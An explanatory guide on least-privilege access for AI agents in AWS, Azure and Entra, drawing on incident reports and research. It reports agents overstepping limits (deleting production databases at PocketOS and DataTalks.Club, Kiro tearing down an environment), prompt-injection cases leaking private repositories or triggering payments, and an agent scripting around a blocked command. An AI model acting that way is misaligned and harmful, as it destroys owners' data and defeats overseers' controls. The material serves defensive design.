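Keeping reusable secrets out of the agent's files altogether is better still. For agents in Entra, Microsoft prefers managed identities, whose credentials Azure stores and replaces automatically. It advises against using client secrets, which are in effect passwords for programs, on production systems. AWS offers a token vault that releases a credential only to the combination of agent and user that obtained it, according to AWS's *AgentCore Identity terminology*.

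In Entra, companies create agent identities from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credential used to obtain tokens for those identities. Several agents can share a blueprint, so anyone who got hold of its credential might be able to act as all of them. An agent that only writes reports should not share a blueprint with one that can change the payroll.

### The PocketOS deletion

In the PocketOS incident, a coding agent used a leftover key to delete the rental software company's production database. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by founder Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company's hosting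 provider.

The agent looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services, but the token's scope was far wider and included deleting volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Within nine seconds, the production database on that volume was gone. The backups appeared to be gone as well because, according to Crane, Railway kept them on the same volume.

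Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April 2026 that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, implies that it happened on Saturday, but Friday must be right because Crane also places the deletion on the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April.

The data were recovered, though many accounts of the incident still report them as lost. When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup and Railway could not tell him whether it could recover anything newer. On Sunday he posted that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had stepped in and recovered the data within 30 minutes. Cooper confirmed this to ABC News. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab also wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*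 that the customer was running again "with all their data". The OECD's entry records the loss of all the backups, which is what Crane believed on Saturday.

Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. PocketOS could hardly have relied on the off-site backups. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's volume that was deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee described deletion through this route as immediate and permanent.

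A token that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. The agent could still have found it and tried to use it, but Railway would have refused the request. PocketOS may not have been able to get such a token, however. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower tokens, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment. He concedes that Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access.

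Those narrower tokens are restricted by where they work, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe an ordinary token that allows only domain changes. The domains probably belonged to the production environment, so even a token for that environment alone might have been able to delete the production volume. Without a domain-only token, PocketOS's best option was to keep the token somewhere the agent couldn't read. An expiry date would have helped only if it had passed before that Friday.

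Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) on 1 May that deletions through its programming interface would now wait 48 hours, as those made through its website already did. It has so far only promised to make the differences between tokens clearer. For agents, Railway recommends its MCP server, which uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. An agent can still make a bad change to a project it is allowed to reach, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection in writing that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

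### What NIST has published

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far published no official standard on agent identity. In February 2026 it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in which Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project and invite comments on it. They ask how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can act on business systems with little human supervision.

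NIST proposes to build a demonstration with commercial products and turn it into a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote NIST's paper with three others, reports that the comment period ended on 2 April and drew more than 600 formal responses. The figure comes from *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November on the next steps. Until the guide appears, a company can cite NIST's paper to show that the questions are open, but not to show that an agent complies with it.

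### The cost agent's identity

The Monday report runs on a timer with nobody signed in, so the cost agent acts as an application. The company gives it an agent identity in Entra, with a blueprint that no other agent uses, and an administrator approves its access to SharePoint. Microsoft mentions Teams channels among the resources that can require a user account. If the company's connection to Teams requires one, the agent also gets a user account whose only group membership is the team that receives the summary.

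The agent runs on AWS, where it has its own role and receives temporary credentials that last an hour, so nobody creates an access key for it. Managed identities are an Azure feature, so the agent signs in to Microsoft 365 with a certificate instead, which Microsoft also accepts for production. The company keeps the certificate where the agent's file tools cannot read it.

If someone in the finance team asks the agent to change something, the agent has to use that person's permissions. It can answer questions about the cloud bill under its own identity, as long as everyone who can ask is allowed to see the bill.

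The sponsor is a group made up of the finance manager and two people from the cloud team. Running the agent on the manager's own account would have been quicker, but it would also have given the agent access to payroll files and board papers it doesn't need.

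## Limiting permissions to the task

Giving the cost agent its own account keeps it away from the payroll files, but somebody still has to decide what that account may do. An ordinary program can keep the same permissions for years. An agent's tasks vary, so permissions that cover all of them give it more access than any one task requires.

The GitHub coding assistant has more access than its task requires. Its token opens about 40 tools in all the user's projects, for a summary that needs two. Parkinson and colleagues also consider the assistant's later tasks. A token that can only read the one repository (a project's stored code) would be enough for the summary. But the user then asks for a fix to a failing build, which requires write access, and the request after that may concern a different repository. Anyone who has to issue a new token each time will be tempted to issue one with broad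 access and leave it in place.

The paper cites a reported attack in which text planted in a public repository led an agent with a wide token to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A narrow token would have prevented this because the agent could not have accessed the private repositories.

Scripts also often have more permissions than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Most of these go unused because a workflow's steps are fixed, but an agent that misjudges its task may use any excess permission it has.

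### Where access can be narrowed

Surapani and colleagues distinguish five levels at which a company can limit an agent:

- The tools the model can see. An assistant that summarises issues doesn't need a tool that deletes repositories.
- Whether the current step needs the call. An agent may need to send one message at the end of a job and none before.
- The arguments of the call, such as the recipient, the path or the amount. Permission to send email covers every address in the world unless something restricts the recipient.
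- The data that comes back. A tool can remove account numbers before the result reaches the model.
- What a sub-agent inherits. A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of the job, and it should get no more access than that part needs.

People easily overlook the last level. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential.

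Hiding a tool does little if the agent can also run commands, because it can do almost anything from a command line. In that case, the limits have to apply to the commands' arguments or to the credential the agent uses. Placing a check close to the model gives it more information about the task but makes it easier to bypass. A check in the system that holds the data is hard to bypass, but the reason for the request is seldom available there.

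Some research systems limit agents with fixed rules. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes Progent, which checks the tool name and arguments of every call against written rules, so the model's reasoning doesn't affect whether a call is allowed. The paper also points out that a call can satisfy every rule even when the evidence behind it is out of date. For example, a disk that was idle on Monday may be in use by Thursday, but a rule that allowed its deletion on Monday would still allow it.

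### Whether agents choose the weaker tool

Unneeded permissions would matter less if agents reliably picked the least powerful tool that does the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do, using ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools are ordinary, and three have more power than the task needs, such as administrator access or the ability to skip validation. The ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a dropped connection. A scenario counts against the agent if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

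Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 stayed below 10%. Infrastructure tasks, the kind the cost agent does, produced some of the highest rates, such as 46.4% for DeepSeek-v3.2.

The errors greatly increased GPT-5.2's use of high-privilege tools. It started with a high-privilege tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. General safety training didn't solve the problem. Training Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests lowered its harm score on a separate test from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of over-privileged tools to 27.0%.

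Most companies can't retrain a model, but they can edit a tool's description. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in October 2026 in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models under five conditions. The baseline added nothing, and a control added irrelevant labels giving each tool's typical response time. The other three conditions added a label giving each tool's privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry at the same level after an error, or both.

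The privilege labels reduced premature use of high-privilege tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, from 38.4% to 19.1% on Qwen3.5-397B. The irrelevant labels had no such effect on any model. But much of the improvement was only a delay. With privilege labels, Qwen3.5-397B more often tried all three ordinary tools before using a high-privilege one. ToolPrivBench doesn't count that as a failure, even though each ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Its count can therefore leave out much of the high-privilege tool use. Without labels, Kimi K2.5 used a high-privilege tool prematurely in 18.0% of scenarios but used one at some point in 87.3%.

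A stricter measure is the share of scenarios an agent completed without using any high-privilege tool. The table shows this share for the five larger models.

| Model | No additions | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
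| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude's figures are low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. The other models mostly continued with more power than they needed.

Labels and instructions are easy to add and worth including, but the model still decides which tool to use. Both tests were simulations, and newer models may choose better. Still, if a task never needs the administrator's tool, removing it is more dependable than asking the agent not to use it.

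### Predicting what a task needs

A company could also work out the permissions before each task starts. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested this on 600 synthetic office tasks for a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of 15 possible ones such as reading a database or sending external email. The system first restricts the agent to its department's permissions. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs, and the agent receives only those.

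Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and used an agent with all 15 permissions as the baseline. On 100 tasks kept out of the training data, the department limits alone removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%. Few companies give an agent every permission, so a comparison with the department limits is fairer. The predictions removed 78.3% of the weighted total that remained under those limits.

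These totals also include permissions that the system should have granted. It withheld at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for practical use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a necessary permission, and average precision had to be at least 0.90, which means that about nine in ten granted permissions are necessary. No version met both conditions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, as the predictor, only 11% of tasks lacked a necessary permission, but 42% received at least one they didn't need.

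Part of the error came from permissions that were too broad. Permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. It covers both harmless and sensitive tables, so no predictor can allow access to one and not the other. PocketOS had a similar problem because its hosting provider apparently offered no token limited to domain changes.

Noyan also tested rules against risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests. The rules had no effect while the predictions worked. With the predictions switched off, the rules removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions, but the agent held both.

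### Charging for extra access

The permissions a task needs can depend on what the agent discovers halfway through, which can't be predicted at the start. In the paper with the GitHub example, Parkinson and colleagues propose *elastic least privilege* for such tasks. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and gets more as it needs them, up to a limit its owner sets. A separate program issues temporary credentials for the extra permissions. Each minute the agent holds them uses up part of a budget that refills slowly. When the budget is empty, the program withdraws all the extra permissions.

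The basic price is

price per minute = multiplier × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions)

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The multiplier rises as the agent gets closer to a combination that the company forbids. The paper's example follows the Rule of Two, which forbids one session from combining untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of these three properties that the session already has or would gain from the request. One property gives 1.5 and two give 3. The program always refuses a request that would add the third. A property still counts after the agent returns the access, because the model has already read the text.

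Suppose the coding assistant has to repair a build in a public repository. It has read public issues, which strangers can write, so one property is present and reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository can publish data, which adds the second property, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Repeated requests raise this rate, here to 14. If the agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then holds both permissions for six minutes and gives them back, it uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If it asked for both at the start and held them for 20 minutes, it would use 240.

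In a second example, an injected instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The program blocks publishing because it would complete the forbidden combination. The budget is less effective at limiting the collecting. By the time it runs out, the agent has gained access to 8 of the user's 48 private repositories, each for 11 to 18 minutes. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that data can leak in seconds, so they would forbid irreversible actions outright or require approval for each use.

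Elastic least privilege is an untested proposal. Its figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen for illustration. The October experiment tested something close to one component, the visible price, and found that it mostly delayed the use of powerful tools, but the experiment did not include a limited budget. The scheme also assumes that every route to a system passes through the program that issues credentials. An agent that finds an old key in a file, as happened at PocketOS, could use it without drawing on its budget.

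### Misread tasks, refusals and delay

Permissions can be limited to a task only if the person or system setting them understands the task correctly. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models tried to infer the permissions needed for a chain of actions. They left out some that were needed and granted others that were never used, including sensitive ones. Making such a system stricter reduces unnecessary permissions but also withholds more of the necessary ones. An outsider who can influence the task description may also cause the system to grant broader permissions than the user intended.

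The best way to address this is to keep predictions within a limit that a person has written, as Noyan does with the department limits. A misreading may then give the agent a permission it doesn't need today, but never one the company has ruled out for it.

Wrong refusals are a harder problem. If nearly a quarter of tasks stalled, most offices would soon switch the system off. Noyan argues that an unnecessary permission is worse than a missing one, which only delays the work, because an attacker can use it. Noyan would therefore make the system strict about dangerous permissions and lenient about harmless ones. A company can also run a sensible trial in which the system logs what it would have refused but blocks nothing, although this offers no protection during the trial.

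The published benchmarks that Noyan cites suggest that the checks add about a second or less, whichever predictor the company uses. Waiting for a person takes much longer. If the cost agent is refused permission at six on a Monday morning, the finance team has no report until somebody arrives. People who receive many approval requests also start to approve them without reading them.

Another objection is that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what agents can do together. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another agent's access to it. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence each other, through a shared file or direct messages, and reviewing their permissions jointly. The method is a design theory with a made-up example, and it adds to least privilege without replacing it. The underlying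 point is still easy to apply when one agent writes a file that another acts on, since the first then has some control over what the second does.

Much of the difficulty in limiting permissions comes from using one agent for everything. If an agent does the same job every week, someone can list its permissions and check them against its log after a month. Prediction and pricing are meant for general-purpose agents, and there is still little evidence for them. A company that can split the work among several narrow agents will usually be better off doing so, provided it checks what those agents pass to one another.

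### Who has to narrow the access

No single party controls all five levels. The agent's developer can tie permissions to the current task, check access before each tool call and limit how many calls the agent makes. The company that deploys the agent decides which tasks are outside the agent's job, which requests need fresh authorisation and how much of the host machine the agent can access. The cloud platform supplies isolated environments with restricted access to files and the network. A buyer should find out which of these limits the product already enforces. If the agent is open-source and runs on the company's own machines, the company has to set up most of the limits itself.

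In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It recommends issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed and withdrawing the extra rights as soon as the subtask ends. Agents should not be able to change their own permissions. The agencies also suggest that organisations consider whether they could simplify or drop a repetitive process instead of automating it.

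In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. Later, an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent made the requests.

The Monday cost report easily fits the agencies' advice. Deleting the company's storage is hard to call low-risk, so the agent should have permission to do it as rarely and narrowly as possible, if at all.

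### The cost agent before and after the request to delete

The agent's permissions for the report are fixed because the task doesn't change. It can read the cloud bill and list storage with its size, labels and date of last use. It can also save a file in one SharePoint folder and post in one Teams channel. It cannot open the stored data, delete anything or change permissions.

When the manager asks for the idle storage to be deleted, the quickest change would be to add deletion to this list. The agent would then have that permission every week, even when there was nothing to delete, and whenever someone in finance asked about the bill.

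The company instead makes each clean-up a separate task. The finance manager has no right to delete storage, so a cloud engineer who has that right starts the task. The engineer reads the agent's report and copies the names of the disks that can be deleted into a list that the agent cannot edit. Using the report itself as the list would let the agent choose the limits of its own access.

| | Weekly report | Clean-up task |
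|---|---|---|
| Tools the model sees | Read the bill, list storage, save a report, post a message | List storage, delete a disk |
| When it may use them | Whenever it runs | For one hour after the engineer starts the task |
| Arguments | One SharePoint folder, one Teams channel | Only disks on the engineer's list |
| Data returned | Costs, sizes, labels and dates of last use | Sizes, labels and dates of last use |
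| Sub-agents | None | None |

In the clean-up, the model now only has to leave out any disk that looks doubtful. If it confuses two disks, the worst it can do is delete one that the engineer listed. A disk may have come back into use after the engineer made the list, so the program that carries out the call rechecks the date of last use just before each deletion.

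## Granting access to AWS and Azure command lines

The cost agent in the clean-up task has only one tool that can change anything, and it deletes a single disk. A cloud CLI offers thousands of operations, and some of them remove far more. Azure keeps related resources in a resource group, and one short command deletes the group along with every server, database and network in it. Azure's CLI prompts for confirmation, but a standard option skips the prompt, and unattended programs use that option because nobody is there to answer. Most AWS CLI commands don't prompt at all. Deleting a database on the AWS website requires typing a confirmation phrase, but deleting it from the command line doesn't.

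Test and production systems look alike from a command line. A typical AWS command contains an action and the identifier of a resource, but the active credential determines the account. The same command may therefore clean up a test system or take down the production one. In Azure, most commands need a subscription, the unit Azure uses to separate and bill a customer's resources. Microsoft's *What are the Azure MCP Server tools?* explains that the company's server for agents can take the subscription from earlier in the conversation. If someone was discussing production earlier, the next command may run there even if it was meant for a test system.

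Cloud providers run commands as soon as they accept them, and a deletion usually can't be canceled. PocketOS lost its production volume in nine seconds. A person watching the agent's output will often see a mistake only after it has happened.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer stopped working in one region in mainland China. Customers use this service to see what they spend on AWS, so the cost agent would probably read it every Monday.

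The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter and reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

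Amazon blamed user error. It said that a role with the wrong permissions had caused the event, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had asked about it. Amazon rejected the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened in another part of Amazon.

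The two accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon told the Financial Times it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so Amazon concedes that they were. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, but that Kiro had its operator's permissions.

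If the newspaper's sources are right about Kiro's decision, somebody should have seen the plan before the agent deleted anything in production. If Amazon's explanation is right, the agent's role should have had fewer permissions. In either case, a role that could update the environment but not delete it would have blocked the reported plan.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage. Its claim that Kiro's involvement was a coincidence is harder to accept, because few engineers would tear down a live service to change it, and Amazon has a commercial interest in defending Kiro. But nobody outside the company has shown why Kiro did this, and Wang and colleagues couldn't reproduce the behavior.

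Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents. Reviewing access is also a weaker check than reviewing the change itself, because a colleague who approves an engineer's access may never see what the agent does with it.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code destroyed DataTalks.Club's live course platform, including a database with two and a half years of student work. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, by founder Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in detail.

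The agent was using Terraform, a tool that builds and destroys cloud resources from a description file. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. It compares the state file with the description, then creates, changes or deletes resources until the two match. Its destroy command deletes every resource listed in the state file.

Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate, but he added it to the course platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He gave further details in an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, including that the platform's test and live versions already shared one state file. The two accounts give this sequence:

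1. Grigorev was working on a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without a record of the existing systems, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources. He had expected five or six.
2. He had turned off Claude's permission checks, so the agent began creating them while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it partway.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates with the AWS CLI and delete only those. He said that production was off limits and asked to see the list first.
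4. Meanwhile he copied the real state file from the old laptop in an archive and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the real state file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent then proposed to run Terraform's destroy command, which it called "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources through the CLI. That sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it run. It deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers.

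The automatic backups disappeared with the database. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, which by itself only produced duplicates. While the laptop's state file listed only those duplicates, the destroy command would have removed nothing else, as Grigorev expected. The same command became dangerous once the correct state file arrived. His instruction to leave production alone didn't help, because the command doesn't name the systems it will delete.

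Separate state files for test and production would have helped only if the agent had never received the production file. A separate AWS account for production would have been safer, because an agent with credentials for only the test account could not have deleted the live database, even if it had unpacked the wrong file.

Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in AWS and Terraform, moved the state file to shared storage and given the new website its own Terraform project. He wrote in his account of the incident that agents no longer run Terraform commands for him, and that he reads each plan and runs it himself. He kept a single AWS account because he works alone and didn't want the overhead, but told Rootly that he would separate test and production if he had a team for each service. A company whose customers depend on the live system has much less reason to accept the risk of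 keeping both in one account.

### The Amazon Q near miss

Both of those losses began with a legitimate task, but in July 2025 an outsider nearly reached users' command lines through Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Many programmers use it through an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the weakness to a GitHub token in the extension's build system that had too broad a scope. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the next release, version 1.84.0, automatically included the code.

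AWS found that the code had reached users but failed because of a syntax error, so it changed nothing in any customer's systems. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity and describes the code as inert and designed to call Amazon Q's command-line tool. If the code had worked, the incident could have been much more serious, depending on what each user's credentials allowed.

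Customers did not choose that GitHub token and had little chance of spotting the bad release, but they could limit what the assistant could do on their own systems. A role without deletion rights would have protected their cloud resources whether or not the code worked. Updating promptly also matters. In June 2026, AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that a flaw in software behind the Amazon Q extensions let a malicious project run commands automatically if a user opened and trusted it. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.65.0 of that software.

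### Keeping production separate and access read-only

AWS and Azure offer comparable controls, though the equivalents are sometimes loose.

| Control | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate production | Accounts | Subscriptions |
| Read-only access | ReadOnlyAccess policy or a custom role | Reader role or a custom role |
| Denials that override grants | Explicit denies in a role's policies or across the organisation | Deny settings on a deployment stack, or an Azure Policy rule |
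| Protection from deletion | Deletion protection on certain resources | Resource locks |
| Limits on an agent's tool server | Policies that check a mark on the request | Startup options of the Azure MCP Server |
| Preview of a change | CloudFormation change sets | What-if |
| Spending limits | Budgets with alerts and some automatic actions | Budgets with alerts, and a hard limit on some credit-based subscriptions |

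A credential from one AWS account can't access another account unless someone grants it permission. Azure subscriptions also separate resources, but one Entra identity can hold roles in several subscriptions, and a role granted on a group of subscriptions applies to all of them. An Azure customer therefore has to check what the agent's identity can do in each subscription, including those the agent doesn't need for its work.

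This separation stops an agent from changing the live system when it means to change the test one, a mistake that happened with Replit's shared database. It doesn't help when the task is meant for production, as Kiro's apparently was, or if the agent can access a production credential on a test machine. Wang and colleagues advise developers to keep production credentials away from agents, which is easier when those credentials belong to a different account.

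Within each account, AWS recommends first checking whether read-only access would be enough, as it often is for analysis and reports. A read-only role prevents any accidental deletion or change made with that credential, but it does not prevent leaks. AWS's ready-made ReadOnlyAccess policy allows the holder to open many stored files as well as list them, so an agent that only needs the names and sizes of disks should have a custom role. Azure's Reader role shows how resources are set up but generally not the data inside them.

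### Denials that override grants

Roles tend to gain permissions over time. AWS describes agents that start with read-only access and gradually gain write and delete access because developers add permissions and never remove them. An explicit deny guards against this because it still blocks an action even if someone later allows it.

A company can also limit a role with a permission boundary, a policy that sets the most the role can do, whatever its other policies grant. A service control policy sets a similar maximum for whole accounts. AWS suggests giving agents their own roles and attaching boundaries to those. If an agent uses a developer's own role, a boundary on that role restricts the developer too. Service control policies don't apply to the organisation's management account, so an agent should not run there.

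AWS customers can write a deny into any policy, but Azure has no direct equivalent. Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments* describes deny assignments, which block an action even when a role permits it, but as of December 2025 customers could not create them directly. They could get them through a deployment stack, a set of resources that Azure manages together. A stack can be set to block only deletion, or both deletion and changes.

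An agent that manages such a stack shouldn't be able to lift the restriction. Microsoft's *Create and deploy Azure deployment stacks in Bicep* describes a Contributor role that can manage stacks but cannot create or remove their deny assignments. The page says Azure is still rolling out enforcement of the underlying permission region by region, so the company should test the role before relying on it.

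Azure Policy can also block deletions. In an example from Microsoft, a rule blocks the deletion of any database account with a production label, and of any resource group that contains one. But the rule doesn't apply when someone deletes the whole subscription. An agent with permission to remove the policy could also remove it first, because Azure exempts policy assignments from this protection so that customers can't lock themselves out.

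Rules that deny deletion often don't cover indirect deletion. In Azure, a rule that protects only a child resource has no effect when someone deletes its parent. In AWS, terminating a server can delete its attached disk even if the role lacks permission to delete disks. Rules that depend on labels also fail if the agent can edit the labels.

Filtering commands is an even weaker safeguard. Grigorev told Rootly about a social media post in which someone had blocked a deletion command, and the coding agent wrote a script that did the deletion instead. This is only an anecdote, but Wang and colleagues saw something similar when harmful actions took a new form. Denying permission for the operation itself blocks the script too.

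### Locks and deletion protection

Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* describes locks that apply to everyone, including administrators, until someone removes them. A delete lock prevents deletion but allows changes, while a read-only lock prevents both. If one resource in a group has a delete lock, Azure won't delete any of the group, which would stop a short command from removing an entire environment.

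Locks protect resources but generally not the data inside them. An agent can't delete a locked database server, but it can still empty the tables if it has access to them. The Replit deletion was a loss of this kind. Locks can also disrupt ordinary work. A read-only lock on a resource group prevents anyone from starting its virtual machines, and a delete lock on the group that Azure's backup service creates makes backups fail. The Owner and User Access Administrator roles include permission to remove locks, so an agent with either role can remove a lock and then delete the resource.

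AWS offers deletion protection on certain resources, such as databases, but has no general lock for an entire group of resources. Deletion protection would have stopped Terraform's destroy command from deleting the DataTalks.Club database, although the command could still have deleted many of the servers around it. As Grigorev notes, someone can turn the protection off from the command line, so it mainly adds a deliberate step before a resource can be deleted. The protection is stronger if the agent's role has no permission to change the setting.

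### Rules for an agent's tool server

AWS itself marks calls that come through its managed MCP servers, so a caller can't fake the mark. A policy can use the mark to target calls through all of these servers or a single one, and AWS gives an example that blocks every action through them across an organisation. If the company runs its own MCP server, that server has to add a label when it requests credentials, so a rule based on the label depends on the server's code adding it correctly.

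A rule that blocks deletions only when they go through an AWS MCP server doesn't stop an agent from deleting the same resources through the AWS CLI, which coding assistants can usually run. AWS therefore suggests removing general command-line tools from agents that don't need them. AWS also used to have separate permissions for its MCP servers, and now warns that rules denying those permissions have no effect. A company that still relies on such rules may wrongly believe it has blocked its agents.

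Microsoft's settings work inside the Azure MCP Server. The server has a read-only mode, off by default, that stops an agent from changing resources through the server. It can also offer only certain services or tools, and it asks the user to confirm before it returns passwords and other secrets. But the server uses the user's own sign-in or a managed identity, so an agent that can also run the Azure CLI under the same identity can still make changes there.

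### Previews and spending limits

A preview lists what a change would create, alter and delete before anything happens. Terraform can produce one for either cloud. CloudFormation, AWS's own tool for building resources from a description file, provides previews called change sets, and Azure's version is called what-if. Most individual CLI commands have no preview. Some AWS commands offer a dry run, but it only checks whether the caller has permission.

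In a file of recommended instructions, AWS advises agents to prefer description files over direct commands. This makes it possible to preview changes, but it is no protection by itself, because the DataTalks.Club deletion also went through a tool that uses description files.

Previews are good at catching unexpected replacements, such as when an agent changes a setting that forces the cloud to delete a database and build a new one. At DataTalks.Club, the first preview revealed the problem, but the agent could apply the plan without waiting, so Grigorev had only moments to react. Nobody checked a preview of the final deletion against the list of duplicates. It is safer to give the agent a role that can produce plans but not apply them, and have a person or a separate program apply the exact plan that someone reviewed. The reviewer still has to recognise which listed resources matter.

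Spending limits address costly mistakes, such as an agent starting hundreds of expensive servers. AWS budgets can send alerts, attach a restrictive policy or stop selected servers. Azure budgets send alerts and can trigger a customer-built response, but don't stop anything themselves. Azure's hard spending limit is available only on certain credit-based subscriptions. Cost data reaches both systems hours late, so a fast agent can run up a large bill before a budget responds. Quotas on the number or size of servers work sooner because the cloud refuses any request that would exceed them. These controls don't catch deletions, which usually lower the bill.

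### The cost agent's role in AWS

The company keeps test and production in separate AWS accounts and runs the agent in a third. From there, the agent can assume a read-only role in each of the other two. It reads each account's costs from within that account, so it doesn't need access to the organisation's management account.

The clean-up task gets a second role, so the reading role stays as it is.

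| | Reading role | Clean-up role |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | See costs; list disks with their sizes, labels and usage | List disks with their sizes, labels and usage; delete the disks on the engineer's list |
| Explicitly denied | Delete or change anything; open stored data | Delete a disk labelled "keep"; shut down a server; open stored data; change labels or permissions |

The company also has an organisation-wide rule that forbids agents from deleting anything. The company has to add an exception for the clean-up role, because the rule's explicit deny would otherwise override the role's new permission. The ban on deleting disks labelled "keep" has no exception, and only the cloud team can change that label.

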